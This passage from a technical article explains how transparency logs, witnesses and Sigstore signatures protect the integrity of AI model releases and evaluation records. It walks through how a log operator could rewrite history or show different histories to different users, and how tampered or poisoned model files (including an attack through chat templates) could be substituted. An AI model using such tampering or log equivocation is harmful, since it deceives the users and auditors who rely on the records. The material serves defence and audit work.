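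The hospital learns nothing about the other seven records except a few hashes. This is useful when a log contains several customers' records. However, a short or predictable record needs the stronger protection of a commitment, because an outsider could guess its contents and check the guess by hashing it.

### Proving that the log only grew

An inclusion proof concerns one version of the log. To find out whether a later version still contains everything in an earlier one, the hospital needs a consistency proof. Suppose it saved the root when the log had six entries, and the firm has now published a root for eight. The proof again consists of three hashes: the nodes over 4-5, 6-7 and 0-3. From these the hospital computes both roots:

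```
old root  =  H(0x01 || 0-3 || 4-5)

4-7       =  H(0x01 || 4-5 || 6-7)
new root  =  H(0x01 || 0-3 || 4-7)
```

The hospital compares the old root it calculated with the one it saved, and the new root it calculated with the one the firm published. Both calculations use the hashes for entries 0-3 and 4-5. If both roots match, the first six entries are the same and in the same order in both versions, and entries 6 and 7 come after them. The hospital can confirm this without seeing any of the records.

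The length of the proof depends on where the earlier version ended. If the hospital had saved the root at four entries, it would need only the hash of entries 4-7, because its saved root would already be the hash of entries 0-3. A proof from three entries to eight takes four hashes.

### Changing entry 2

Two years later the family sues, and the firm wants a better figure in entry 2. If it edits the stored record but leaves the hashes alone, the inclusion proof for entry 2 fails. The edited record produces a different leaf, and combining that leaf with leaf 3, 0-1 and 4-7 gives the wrong root. But Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures*, a guide to software for running such logs, warns that someone who requests the record without the proof would not notice the change.

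A more careful firm would also recompute the four hashes that depend on entry 2 (leaf 2, 2-3, 0-3 and the root) and publish the new root as the root for eight entries. Every inclusion proof would then work again, including those for entry 7 and the altered entry 2, so a newcomer to the log would find nothing wrong.

The consistency proof from size 6 exposes the change. The firm has to send a hash for the node over 0-3, and neither of its two versions will do:

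| Hash the firm sends for 0-3 | Old root, against the one the hospital saved | New root, against the one the firm published |
|---|---|---|
| The original | Matches | Does not match |
| The recomputed one | Does not match | Matches |

The hospital now knows that the eight-entry log does not extend the six-entry one, but it can't tell from the roots which entry changed or what the original figure was. If it also kept the original evaluation result and the inclusion proof from that time (leaf 3, 0-1 and 4-5), it can show the court that this exact document was entry 2. If it kept only the root, it can prove that the firm rewrote the history, but the court would still need a copy of the original from elsewhere.

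### How the proofs grow

Each level of the tree adds one hash to an inclusion proof, and doubling the number of entries adds one level. A proof for a log of n entries therefore needs about log<sub>2</sub>(n) hashes. The table compares this with a hash chain, assuming SHA-256 and a randomly chosen entry.

| Entries | Merkle inclusion proof | Hash chain, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 hashes, 96 bytes | About 4 hashes, 128 bytes |
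| 1,000 | 10 hashes, 320 bytes | 500 hashes, 16 KB |
| 1 million | 20 hashes, 640 bytes | 500,000 hashes, 16 MB |
| 1 billion | 30 hashes, 960 bytes | 500 million hashes, 16 GB |

Consistency proofs are about as short. Laurie and colleagues put the upper limit for a log of n entries at log<sub>2</sub>(n), rounded up, plus one. For a billion entries, that is 31 hashes, or just under a kilobyte.

The operator does more work with a tree than with a chain, because a new entry can change a hash at every level, but the extra work is modest in practice. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach could add 1,750 events per second to their tree on a single processor core, with most of the time spent on signatures. When they moved the signing elsewhere, the rate rose to 10,500.

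### Checkpoints

A log's operator publishes its root in a checkpoint, which is a signed statement of the log's current size and root. Laurie and colleagues call these statements signed tree heads. *Transparency Log Checkpoints*, a specification from the Community Cryptography Specification Project (C2SP), defines a short text format for them. The first line identifies the log, the second gives the number of entries and the third gives the root. The operator's signature follows. The specification's sample checkpoint, for a log of 20,852,163 entries, is about 200 characters long.

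The checkpoint includes the log's size because a checker needs it to determine the shape of the tree and combine the hashes in the right order. The signature prevents the firm from disowning the root. If the firm rewrites its log, the hospital can show two checkpoints signed with the firm's key, one for six entries and one for eight, that no consistency proof can connect. C2SP's specification forbids a log from signing such a pair, so the two checkpoints are evidence of misconduct or a stolen key.

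An operator can issue an inclusion proof only after adding the entry to the tree, which may take hours for a large log with servers in several places. Certification authorities were unwilling to wait that long to issue each certificate, so, as Laurie explains, the logs immediately return a signed promise to include the certificate within a fixed period. A shorter period reduces the time that a log operator colluding with a dishonest authority can hide a false certificate.

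### What the proofs depend on

A log's proofs are only as good as its hash function. Dowling and colleagues proved that Certificate Transparency's guarantees against a dishonest operator all follow from collision resistance. If an operator had two different lists of eight entries with the same root, the two trees would match at the top and differ at the bottom. Somewhere in between, two different inputs must have the same hash, which is a collision. An operator who can cheat in this way can therefore break the hash function.

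If the firm could find hash collisions, it could register one evaluation result and later show the court a different one with the same leaf hash. Earlier checkpoints would not reveal the swap, because every inclusion and consistency proof would be valid for both results.

SHA-256 processes data in 64 steps, and cryptographers test it by attacking versions with fewer steps. Practical attacks had produced collisions for 31 steps before Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) set out to extend them in *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2*. Later attacks in the same year reached several more steps but are still far from the full function. Operators of a log that must serve as evidence for decades should still plan to replace SHA-256. Haber and Stornetta pointed out in 1991 that a broken hash function would cast doubt on every time-stamp issued before the break, whereas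 a payment a bank had already authenticated would stay valid.

An outsider who could forge the log's signatures could issue checkpoints in its name and make an honest operator look dishonest, though the tree itself would still be sound. *Transparency Log Checkpoints* now recommends ML-DSA-44, a signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. TrustFabric, a Google team that develops log software, has added ML-DSA to its tools.

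The other requirement is that somebody keeps an earlier checkpoint. Otherwise, the firm can change entry 2, rebuild the tree and sign the new root, and no calculation will reveal the change. Certificate Transparency gives the same warning about audits. An auditor who recomputes every hash will find the rebuilt tree correct unless they have an old root to compare it with.

A checkpoint also covers only the entries that existed when the operator signed it. The one that the hospital saved at size 6 protects entries 0 to 5. The firm can still rewrite entries 6 and 7 without contradicting it, until someone outside the firm saves a later checkpoint. A hospital that collects a checkpoint once a year leaves up to a year's entries open to revision. Collecting one every day takes little storage, because each is a few hundred bytes and the hospital can discard the old one after a successful consistency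 check, unless it needs it as evidence.

Crosby and Wallach add that the operator must not be able to predict which checkpoints will go unchecked. A firm that knows nobody will compare a particular checkpoint with the others can tamper with the entries it covers. Checking a random selection is enough to deter regular tampering, since the chance of escaping every check soon becomes tiny. The hospital can still check only the checkpoints it receives, and the firm could be sending the regulator a different set.

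## What stops a log operator from showing different histories?

A log operator can equivocate by keeping two trees and choosing which one each reader sees. Inclusion and consistency proofs alone do not prevent this, because neither shows whether other readers have the same root.

### Two trees that both pass every check

Suppose the hub in the hospital example runs a public log of model releases, and the hospital installs a model only if it has the firm's signature and an entry in the log. An attacker steals the firm's signing key and signs a tampered version 1.1 that ranks certain urgent letters as routine. The attacker must also log this version to get it installed, but the firm could then see a release it never made. So the attacker also takes over the hub, including the key that signs its checkpoints.

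The log has six entries so far, numbered 0 to 5, and everyone has seen them. The hub now continues it in two ways:

| | Shown to the firm and everyone else | Shown to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Entries 0 to 5 | The same | The same |
| Entry 6 | Hash of the genuine version 1.1 | Hash of the tampered version 1.1 |
| Entry 7 | Another company's release | The same release |
| Inclusion proof for entry 6 | Leaf 7, 4-5, 0-3 | The same three hashes |
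| Root for eight entries | Root A | Root B |
| Consistency proof from six entries | Links the old root to root A | Links the old root to root B |

The hospital hashes its copy of entry 6, combines the result with the three hashes and gets root B, which matches the signed checkpoint it received. Everyone else gets root A, which matches their signed checkpoint. Having saved the root at six entries wouldn't help the hospital, because both trees extend that root correctly.

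Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter (*Gossiping in CT*, 2018) call showing different histories to different clients a partitioning attack, and note that in the extreme case every client could see a different log. Laurie and colleagues accept that a log can evade Certificate Transparency's audits this way. They conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party, a kind of dependence Google had hoped to avoid.

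The attacker has to keep up the deception for as long as the hospital uses the log. No consistency proof can connect root B to a later version of the public tree, so the hub must maintain a separate log for one customer. If the hospital ever obtains root A, it will have two contradictory checkpoints for eight entries, both signed with the hub's key. Each defence below is a way to get both checkpoints to someone who can compare them.

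### Comparing checkpoints between users

In gossip, the users of a log exchange the checkpoints they have received. If the hospital and the firm both hold a checkpoint for eight entries, they only need to compare the roots. If one checkpoint covers eight entries and the other covers ten, they ask the hub for a consistency proof, which it cannot supply if it has shown them different histories.

Comparing checkpoints exposes different histories only if at least one person on each side of the split takes part and the two sides can communicate through a channel the attacker doesn't control. It also detects the attack only after it has happened, so the hospital may have used the tampered model for a week before anyone compares checkpoints.

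Gossip among millions of web browsers also raises a privacy problem. Nordberg and colleagues proposed three gossip methods. In the first, a browser keeps the certificates and logging promises it receives from a website and returns them on a later visit, and the website passes them to auditors. This method relies on the assumption that any interception eventually ends, so that the real website receives the evidence. In the second, browsers leave checkpoints at websites and pick up those left by other visitors. In the third, a browser sends everything to an auditor it trusts with its browsing history.

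A browser that shares a log's promise to include a certificate reveals which website its user visited. Sharing a checkpoint can also identify the user, since a log operator could give one person a unique checkpoint and recognise it when it turns up elsewhere. Nordberg and colleagues therefore proposed letting browsers share only recent checkpoints, and none from logs that issue them very often. Their draft expired in July 2018 without becoming a standard.

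Gossip is more practical for a small supply chain than for the web because participants such as a hospital and a regulator can compare checkpoints by telephone, though someone has to remember to do it.

### Witnesses

A witness is an independent party that checks a log's consistency and countersigns its checkpoints. Under C2SP's *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, the log sends the witness its new checkpoint, the size of the last checkpoint the witness signed, and a consistency proof between the two checkpoints. The witness verifies the log's signature, compares the old size with its own records and checks the proof. If all three checks pass, it saves the new checkpoint and returns a timestamped signature. It needs to store only one checkpoint per log.

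Suppose a witness has already signed root A, which the hub submitted for a log of eight entries. If the hub then submits root B, also for eight entries, the witness finds a different root in its records and refuses to sign. The witness may keep the request, which could be evidence of misconduct.

According to *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, also from C2SP, a witness's signature on a checkpoint means that the checkpoint is the largest consistent version of the log the witness had seen at the stated time. A developer at Sigsum (2022), a free software project for transparency logs, said the signature shows only that nobody has presented a split view to that witness. Other versions may still exist, so users need signatures from several witnesses to conclude that everyone has the same history.

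Witnesses also don't check what the entries contain. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a log for firmware (the software built into devices), where a witness could not tell whether the firmware was legitimate. A witness would countersign a log full of malicious models as long as nobody removed or changed an entry.

The hospital's software can check the countersignatures before it installs anything, without contacting anyone. This avoids the delay and the privacy problem of gossip, but the hospital has to choose its witnesses in advance and decide how many of them must sign.

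### Three signatures out of five

Suppose the hospital and the firm recognise the same five witnesses and accept a checkpoint only if three have signed it. To show them different histories, the hub needs three signatures on root A and three on root B. An honest witness signs only one of the two, so five honest witnesses can provide at most five of the six signatures. The hub therefore needs at least one witness to sign both.

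One is also enough, because the hub decides which checkpoint to send to each witness:

| Witness | Root A | Root B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signs | Never sees it |
| 2 | Signs | Never sees it |
| 3 | Never sees it | Signs |
| 4 | Never sees it | Signs |
| 5 | Signs | Signs |
| Total | 3 | 3 |

If witness 5's operator restores it from an old backup, it may have no record of root A and sign root B without its operator intending to deceive anyone. The witness protocol guards against a similar error by requiring a witness to check and save each checkpoint in a single step. Otherwise, two requests arriving together could set the witness's record back to an earlier log size.

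The log can keep running with two witnesses offline, but it halts with three offline because only two are left to sign. An attacker can tolerate fewer outages because each tree in the table has exactly three signers, so an outage at any one of them stops at least one tree.

In general, if there are n witnesses and the rule requires k signatures, at least 2k − n witnesses must sign both versions to permit a split view, and n − k + 1 must be offline to halt the log. For five witnesses:

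| Signatures required | Witnesses that must sign both versions | Witnesses offline to halt the log |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring only two witnesses would not protect against a split view, because the hub could show one history to one pair of honest witnesses and a different history to another. Requiring four gives much better protection than requiring three, but two simultaneous outages would stop all new releases.

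The calculation assumes that everyone applies the rule. If the firm accepts checkpoints without countersignatures, the hub can show it a tree that no witness has seen, even if three honest witnesses have signed the hospital's tree.

The hub can also show different histories without a second tree. It can log the tampered version openly, obtain the signatures and show the result to the hospital, while it keeps giving the firm the old checkpoint for six entries. Sigsum (2021) described this attack and pointed out that it involves no provable misconduct by the log or any witness. The firm can guard against it by checking the time in each countersignature and requiring three recent ones. The hub then cannot use last month's checkpoint, because a witness that has signed for eight entries will not sign for six again. How the firm's monitoring software should obtain recent signatures is still an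 open question in the witness protocol.

### Which witnesses exist in 2026

Most of the witnesses open to any log are still test systems. In April 2026 Google ran one witness for development and one for staging, the last stage of testing before full service, and was still preparing its production witness. The network operator IPng Networks has a testing witness and a staging witness, and has load-tested the staging one with 50,000 logs at 600 requests per second. Its production witness is under construction and has no launch date. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes another staging witness, whose developers expect it to hit bugs and have not connected its alarms to anyone's phone.

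These figures suggest that capacity is not a major obstacle. Finding enough independent organisations willing to run a witness reliably for years is harder. TrustFabric's ArmoredWitness is a small device that volunteers can plug in at home or at work, and 15 were in use when transparency.dev described the network. Because TrustFabric backs all 15, transparency.dev counts them as a single "reputational unit". A rule that required three of these devices to sign would still depend on one organisation.

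Sigsum has a similar weakness. In *Named policies for Sigsum*, Rudberg (2026) explains that Sigsum's first ready-made rule for production use recognises two logs and three witnesses. Three companies run the witnesses, but all have the same parent company.

Sigstore, the project behind Rekor, has not yet made witnesses part of its standard checks, as far as its announcements show, although the earlier OmniWitness network included Sigstore's log. Sigstore promised to build in witnessing "soon" in *Rekor v2 GA*, its October 2025 announcement of a redesigned log. The new log already handles requests in batches, which takes a few seconds and leaves time to collect countersignatures. In the first quarter, Sigstore (2026) reported that development had finished and that the log would become the default in the coming months, but gave no news of witnesses. Until receipts come with countersignatures,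 a hospital that checks a model against Rekor has to either trust Sigstore not to show different users different histories or compare checkpoints with other users.

### Several logs, or an outside medium

A publisher can also register the same statement in several logs, as Birkholz and colleagues allow, and the statement can carry a receipt from each. If the hospital requires receipts from two logs, the attacker must get the tampered version into both and hide both entries from the firm, so one honest log is enough to expose the tampering. Web browsers already use this defence. Mozilla requires promises from two different log operators for certificates valid for up to 180 days, and three promises for longer ones.

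The operators must be independent, and the firm must watch every log the hospital accepts. A long list of acceptable logs can therefore reduce security. For example, if the hospital accepts any two of ten logs, the attacker can pick the two weakest.

The hospital's software must also count log operators correctly. *CVE-2026-49834* (2026), published in July 2026 by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a flaw in a Sigstore library for Go. When a user required proofs from several logs, the library counted entries instead of log operators, so a single compromised log could satisfy the rule. Version 1.2.0 corrected this.

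Anchoring means publishing a log's root where its operator cannot show different versions to different people. For example, the hub could print its root in a national newspaper every Monday, and the hospital could compare it with the root it holds. If the hub has shown two different trees, at least one will not match the printed root. A public blockchain can also be used for anchoring.

Readers must know exactly where to look, or the hub could print root A in one newspaper and root B in another. Somebody must check that each printed root extends the last one. Anchoring is also slow. If the hospital installs the tampered model on a Tuesday, the next root that could expose it appears six days later.

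Anchoring is more useful for the small firm's own log of evaluation results, where the concern is a dispute years later. A draft published through the IETF (2026), an internet standards body, covers logs like this, where the same party writes the entries and signs the checkpoints. The firm registers its checkpoints with an outside transparency service, which can act as a witness by checking each one against earlier ones. If the firm then gave the regulator one history and the hospital another, the outside record would contain a contradiction.

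### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Even if everyone sees the same log, somebody still has to read it to find improper entries. Millions of devices use a public service at the address 1.1.1.1, run by the internet company Cloudflare, to look up the network addresses of websites. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how Fina, a Croatian certification authority, issued twelve certificates for this address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Anyone who held one of the matching private keys and could intercept a user's traffic might have posed as Cloudflare's service if the user's device trusted Fina. Windows trusted Fina by default, but Android, Apple, Mozilla and Chrome did not.

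Fina explained that its staff had been testing and had entered the wrong address. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

All twelve certificates were in public Certificate Transparency logs. The first dated from 18 February 2024, but nobody raised the matter for more than eighteen months, until a post on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare received private reports on 2 and 3 September, but its staff misjudged both and reacted only to a message on a public mailing list later on 3 September. The same day, Zhang (2025) listed the certificates publicly in *Incident Report* and noted that three were still valid. Fina had already revoked the other nine, five of them within about half an hour and four after 20 to 42 days. After Cloudflare declared an incident, Fina revoked the last three within 19 hours.

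Nobody had tampered with the logs or hidden an entry. Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice, because it runs its own logs and a monitoring service that warns customers about certificates issued for their domains. "We failed three times," it wrote. Its monitor did not raise alerts for certificates that named an IP address. Its filters were too crude for the number of certificates it handles, so staff could not keep up with manual review. It had not switched on alerts for all its domains because they were too noisy.

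In 2015, Google used the same kind of log to find Symantec's false certificates within three days. The two cases differed in who was monitoring the logs and what they were looking for.

Cloudflare also calls the discovery "a lucky one" because Fina could have left its certificates unlogged. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most programs that use 1.1.1.1 do not. Those programs would have accepted the unlogged certificates, and no monitor could have found them.

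### Watching for signatures in one's own name

A model publisher is in much the same position as Cloudflare. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents logging model signatures as a way to monitor signing events, so that a rogue insider cannot release models in the company's name. The log does not prevent such a release, but it gives the company a chance to notice one. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) warns that logging provides much less security if nobody monitors new entries.

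A monitor reads a log's entries and looks for ones that should not be there. The small firm first needs to list every identity whose signatures its customers would accept, such as an engineer's email address and the automated process that builds releases. If it watches only the email address, it repeats Cloudflare's mistake with IP certificates. It then needs to match each new signature to a planned release, so that staff see only the unexplained ones, and to decide who will withdraw a model outside working hours. The last step needs a person because a signature that an insider makes with the normal build process looks like any other.

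Sigstore's tool for this is rekor-monitor. *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs* shows how a publisher can run it every hour on GitHub to check that entries have only been added to the log and to search for the publisher's identities. The security company Trail of Bits made the tool ready for production use in 2025. The funding request, *Sigstore Transparency Log Monitoring*, estimated the work at 320 hours, or two months for one engineer. That is little work for a log that so many projects rely on, which suggests that the delay had more to do with priorities than with technical difficulty.

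Each publisher still has to do some of the work. The redesigned Rekor no longer has a search index, so until Sigstore supplies a replacement, a monitor must read every new entry to find the few that matter. Sigstore also starts a new log at a new address about every six months, and a monitor that keeps reading only the old one will miss later signatures. A public website where publishers could subscribe to alerts was under construction in early 2026, with only an early version available.

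## How is a model signed and logged?

A publisher can watch a log for its own name only if the entry for each release includes that name and the hashes of the exact files. Recording these takes more work for a model than for most programs, because a model is a folder of files, some of them very large. Besides the weights, the folder usually holds a configuration file, a tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model reads) and a template for laying out conversations. Hugging Face recommends splitting weights into files of about 20 GB and accepts none above 50 GB, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025).

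Makers of ordinary software sign in two ways, and Red Hat explains why neither suits models. The first is to pack everything into one file and sign that, as with an operating system's disc image. Changing one line of configuration then means signing the whole package again, and a user who needs only a few files must download all of them to check the signature. The second is to sign each file separately, but then somebody could combine the weights of version 1.1 with the configuration of version 1.0, and every signature would still be valid.

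Signing only the weights is not enough. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and other small files released with a model, which publishers often change after signing the weights. Signing the whole release, and checking the signature when the model runs, would block the attack.

### From a folder of files to one signature

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, formalised a signature format for models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a single signature that covers every file in a release. For version 1.0 of the hospital's model, the small firm's software would go through five steps:

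1. It hashes each file. If a file is large, it can split it into chunks, hash each chunk, and then hash the list of results.
2. It builds a manifest, which lists the path and hash of every file.
3. It writes the manifest as an in-toto statement. In-toto is a standard format for attestations, and the files become the statement's subjects.
4. It signs the statement and puts both into an envelope, so that the list and its signature stay in one file.
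5. It adds whatever a reader needs to check the signature, such as a certificate, and saves the resulting bundle beside the model, usually as "model.sig".

The OpenSSF's software uses chunks of 1 GB by default. The firm's folder might look like this:

| File | Size | Hashing |
|---|---|---|
| chat_template | 4 KB | One hash |
| config.json | 1 KB | One hash |
| tokenizer.json | 9 MB | One hash |
| weights-1 | 5 GB | Five chunks, then a hash of the five results |
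| weights-2 | 5 GB | Five chunks, then a hash of the five results |
| weights-3 | 4 GB | Four chunks, then a hash of the four results |

If C<sub>1</sub> to C<sub>n</sub> are the chunks of a file, its entry in the manifest is

H(H(C<sub>1</sub>) || … || H(C<sub>n</sub>))

This differs from an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the same file, so the hospital's software has to split the file in the same way.

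Because the bundle is a separate file, the firm doesn't need to change the model's format. Red Hat tried the procedure on a small IBM model. After the model passed the check, Red Hat deleted the model's configuration file, and the next check failed with the message "Signature mismatch". NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains that adding a file to a skill can also make a strict check fail. Skills are folders of instructions for AI agents, which NVIDIA publishes and signs in the same format.

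The Coalition for Secure AI notes that separate hashes also let users verify only the files they need when a hub offers the same weights in several file formats.

### Signing with Sigstore

The format works with any kind of key. The OpenSSF's software uses Sigstore by default, which spares developers from having to look after a key. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe the process, which for the firm would run as follows:

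1. The firm's engineer logs in to an account with Google, Microsoft or GitHub. The provider returns a token, a short signed statement that the engineer controls the account.
2. The signing software generates a temporary key pair. It signs the engineer's identity with the private key, to prove that it holds that key.
3. It sends the token, the public key and this proof to Fulcio, Sigstore's certification authority. Fulcio returns a certificate that links the public key to the engineer's email address and typically expires after ten minutes.
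4. The software signs the statement that lists the file hashes.
5. It sends the signature, the certificate and the signing details to Rekor, Sigstore's public log. Rekor adds an entry and returns an inclusion proof.
6. The software puts the certificate and the proof into the bundle. It no longer needs the private key and can delete it.

Automated builds can sign too. GitHub, GitLab and some cloud platforms issue tokens to a build process, and the certificate then names that process instead of a person.

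A thief can use a stolen long-lived key for as long as people trust it, but a temporary key only until its certificate expires. The hospital can still verify the model years later because a timestamp in the bundle shows that the firm signed it while the certificate was valid.

An attacker who takes over the engineer's email account can still request a genuine certificate, and an intruder at Fulcio could issue one to anybody, as happened at DigiNotar. As long as the hospital accepts only logged signatures, the firm's monitor can find both kinds of forgery. Logging also exposes the engineer's email address, which stays in the public log permanently.

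### What the hospital's software checks

Each check on a Sigstore bundle blocks a different attack:

| Check | What an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|
| Fulcio issued the certificate, and it was valid at the time of signing | Make a certificate in the firm's name, or use an expired key |
| The certificate names the expected identity and login provider | Sign a tampered model from any account |
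| The signature matches the statement | Edit the hashes in the manifest |
| The inclusion proof leads to the root in a signed Rekor checkpoint | Sign without leaving an entry for the firm to find |
| The files match the hashes in the statement | Replace the weights and leave the bundle alone |

The identity check is the easiest one to get wrong, because the hospital has to tell the software whose signature to expect. Suppose an attacker tampers with version 1.0, signs it from a newly created Google account and uploads it with a fresh bundle. Fulcio's certificate is genuine, the signature is in Rekor and every file matches its hash, so the attack shows only in the name on the certificate. Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, the documentation for its edition of the signing software, therefore requires users to state both the identity and the login provider, with no default. IBM publishes both for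 its Granite models. The provider matters because a careless one might issue a token for an email address without checking who owns it.

As with a hash, the hospital should get the expected identity from a source the hub does not control, such as its contract. The identity, unlike a hash, can stay the same from one version to the next, so the hospital needs to look it up only once.

A model can pass all five checks and still be an old version with a known fault. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) points out that an attacker who controls the storage can also substitute a different model that the same publisher signed. If the firm also sells a model for sorting invoices, its signature on that model is just as valid. Kliukovkin's design for KServe, a widely used system for running models on groups of servers, therefore also checks the model's name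 and, where possible, its version. The hospital could instead specify the exact hash it approved.

The design also refuses to start a model that has no signature, because otherwise the attacker could delete the bundle. Kliukovkin includes a warning-only mode, meant for a limited period while operators introduce signing, and stresses that it gives no protection.

Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking it before every use, including when a hub receives it and when another developer trains it further. This assumes that nobody has compromised the training computers.

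### How long signing takes

Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed nine large open models on a machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory. They used SHA-256 with 1 GB chunks and averaged five runs. The table shows five of the models, and the last column is each model's size divided by its hashing time.

| Model | Size | Hashing | Hashing and signing | Hashing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
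| gemma-2b | 14 GB | 0.88 s | 1.36 s | 16 GB/s |
| gemma-7b | 48 GB | 1.73 s | 2.23 s | 28 GB/s |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 262 GB | 157 s | 158 s | 1.7 GB/s |
| falcon-180B | 334 GB | 266 s | 267 s | 1.3 GB/s |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 GB | 1,941 s | 1,941 s | 1.2 GB/s |

The signing itself took roughly half a second, mostly waiting for Rekor. That was about a third of the total time for gemma-2b and 0.03% for Llama-3.1-405B, where the whole process took 32 minutes. Verification added only about 6 milliseconds to the hashing time, because the software checks the bundle without contacting an outside service.

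Mixtral-8x22B is 5.5 times the size of gemma-7b but took 91 times as long to hash. Linux keeps recently read files in memory, so the processors could read the smaller models from memory. The larger ones did not fit into the 240 GB of memory, so the processors had to wait for the disk. A faster hash function would therefore hardly help with a very large model. The hospital also cannot expect to hash its 14 GB model in a second if its computer has to read the files from a slow disk.

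Hashing a file in chunks saves time because several processors can work at once. SHA-256 normally works through a file from beginning to end, and each step needs the result of the one before, so only one processor can work on the file. In tests on files from 1 byte to 1 TB, plain hashing was faster for the smallest files, since dividing up the work takes time, but significantly slower from about 1 MB. The chunked method hashed the 1 TB file in 800 seconds, adding 19% to the 69 minutes it took to save the file.

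A user can avoid most of the wait by hashing the model while it downloads. Kliukovkin measured this with a 140 GB file on a server with a much slower disk. The download took 37 minutes, and hashing at the same time made no measurable difference. Hashing afterwards added 20 minutes, or 53%, because the server had to read the whole file from disk again.

Hashing a model during the download does not detect later changes on the hospital's own disk. To catch those, the hospital has to check the model each time it loads it. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, hashed models on the graphics processor (GPU) that runs them, up to 269 times as fast as their baseline on an ordinary processor. They report that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed the larger gemma-2b in under a second, so part of the gain probably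 comes from hashing in parallel rather than from using a GPU in particular.

Checking a model on the GPU also has a security benefit. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) warn that an attacker could alter a model after the main processor has checked it but before it reaches the GPU. Their method checks the copy the GPU will use. They also want the hardware to attest that the check ran correctly, but in 2025 this depended on Intel features that were not yet available.

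### Signing with a long-lived key

A publisher can also use the same format with a private key that it keeps for years. It may do this with or without recording its signatures in a log:

| | Own key, no log | Own key, with log | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the publisher must protect | The private key, for years | The private key, for years | The login account or build system |
| Can it find signatures made by a thief? | Only if a customer reports one | Yes, by watching the log | Yes, by watching the log |
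| Evidence of the signing date | The publisher's word | The log entry | The log entry and timestamp |
| Outside services needed to sign | None | A log | A login provider, Fulcio and Rekor |

NVIDIA signs models with its own key. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells customers to download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then use the certificate to verify the model's signature. The instructions do not mention a log. This method is simple and suits customers whose computers have no internet connection. But if somebody stole the key and sent a tampered model to a single customer, NVIDIA would have no public record where it could find the signature.

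A log closes that gap only if customers reject unlogged signatures, as browsers reject unlogged certificates. In Sigsum, according to Meiklejohn and colleagues, publishers manage their own keys and log each use. The Notary Project, which is mainly used to sign software containers, also lets users manage their own keys but keeps no log.

The date matters if the firm is under suspicion, because the firm could backdate an unlogged signature. If it retrained the model after the family sued and presented the result as version 1.0, that model would not match the log entry from the release date.

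A company that wants logging without public entries can run a private copy of Sigstore, which Red Hat's software supports. The company then operates the log itself, so its customers must again rely on outside copies of the log's checkpoints.

### Who signs models in 2026

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, and its *Model Signature Verification* describes the same practice in 2026. NIM, NVIDIA's software for running models, automatically compares downloaded files with their checksums, but customers have to verify the signatures themselves in a separate step.

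IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore. It calls the feature experimental and warns that future changes may break compatibility. Red Hat offers its edition of the signing software as a "Tech Preview", its label for features that customers can try before Red Hat fully supports them.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Kaggle, Google's model hub, that uses Sigstore to sign each uploaded model automatically under the author's account name. The author does nothing extra, but the signature is only as trustworthy as the account and the hub. Researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face in 2023. If a hub signs every upload automatically, a thief with such a token could probably obtain a valid signature. The author would then have to notice the entry in Rekor. Signing at the end of training, before the model is uploaded, avoids this weakness.

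Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their commits with their own keys. Two studies, from 2023 and 2024, found that fewer than 2% of its models used this feature. Those figures predate the OpenSSF format and are weak evidence of demand for it, but other software repositories have had similar trouble with optional signatures. The Python repository PyPI dropped support for them in 2023 because few publishers signed and many signatures could not be verified. Maven Central, a Java repository, requires signatures on every package.

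In June 2026, Hugging Face began to let automated builds publish models without a stored access token (*Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026). This leaves fewer tokens to steal, but it doesn't sign the models, and Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) lists no model-signing feature for that month. Publishers can still upload a bundle with their models, since it is an ordinary file.

Verification lags behind signing. Kliukovkin found in July 2026 that operators still had to set up signature checks by hand before running a downloaded model. Red Hat distributes an add-on that checks models on server clusters, but an operator has to mark each model to be checked. Kliukovkin's proposal to build the check into KServe was still under review.

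### Compressed copies

Many people run a quantised copy of a model instead of the files that the publisher signed. Quantising stores the weights with less precision so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. This changes the hashes, so the original signature no longer applies. The person who made the copy can sign it, but that signature shows only who made it, not that it faithfully reproduces the original model.

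A user could check a compressed copy of a model by repeating the compression and comparing hashes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face that use GGUF, a common format for compressed models. None recorded everything needed to repeat the compression. For 148 of them, the full-precision weights and any calibration data were available, but the software build details were missing.

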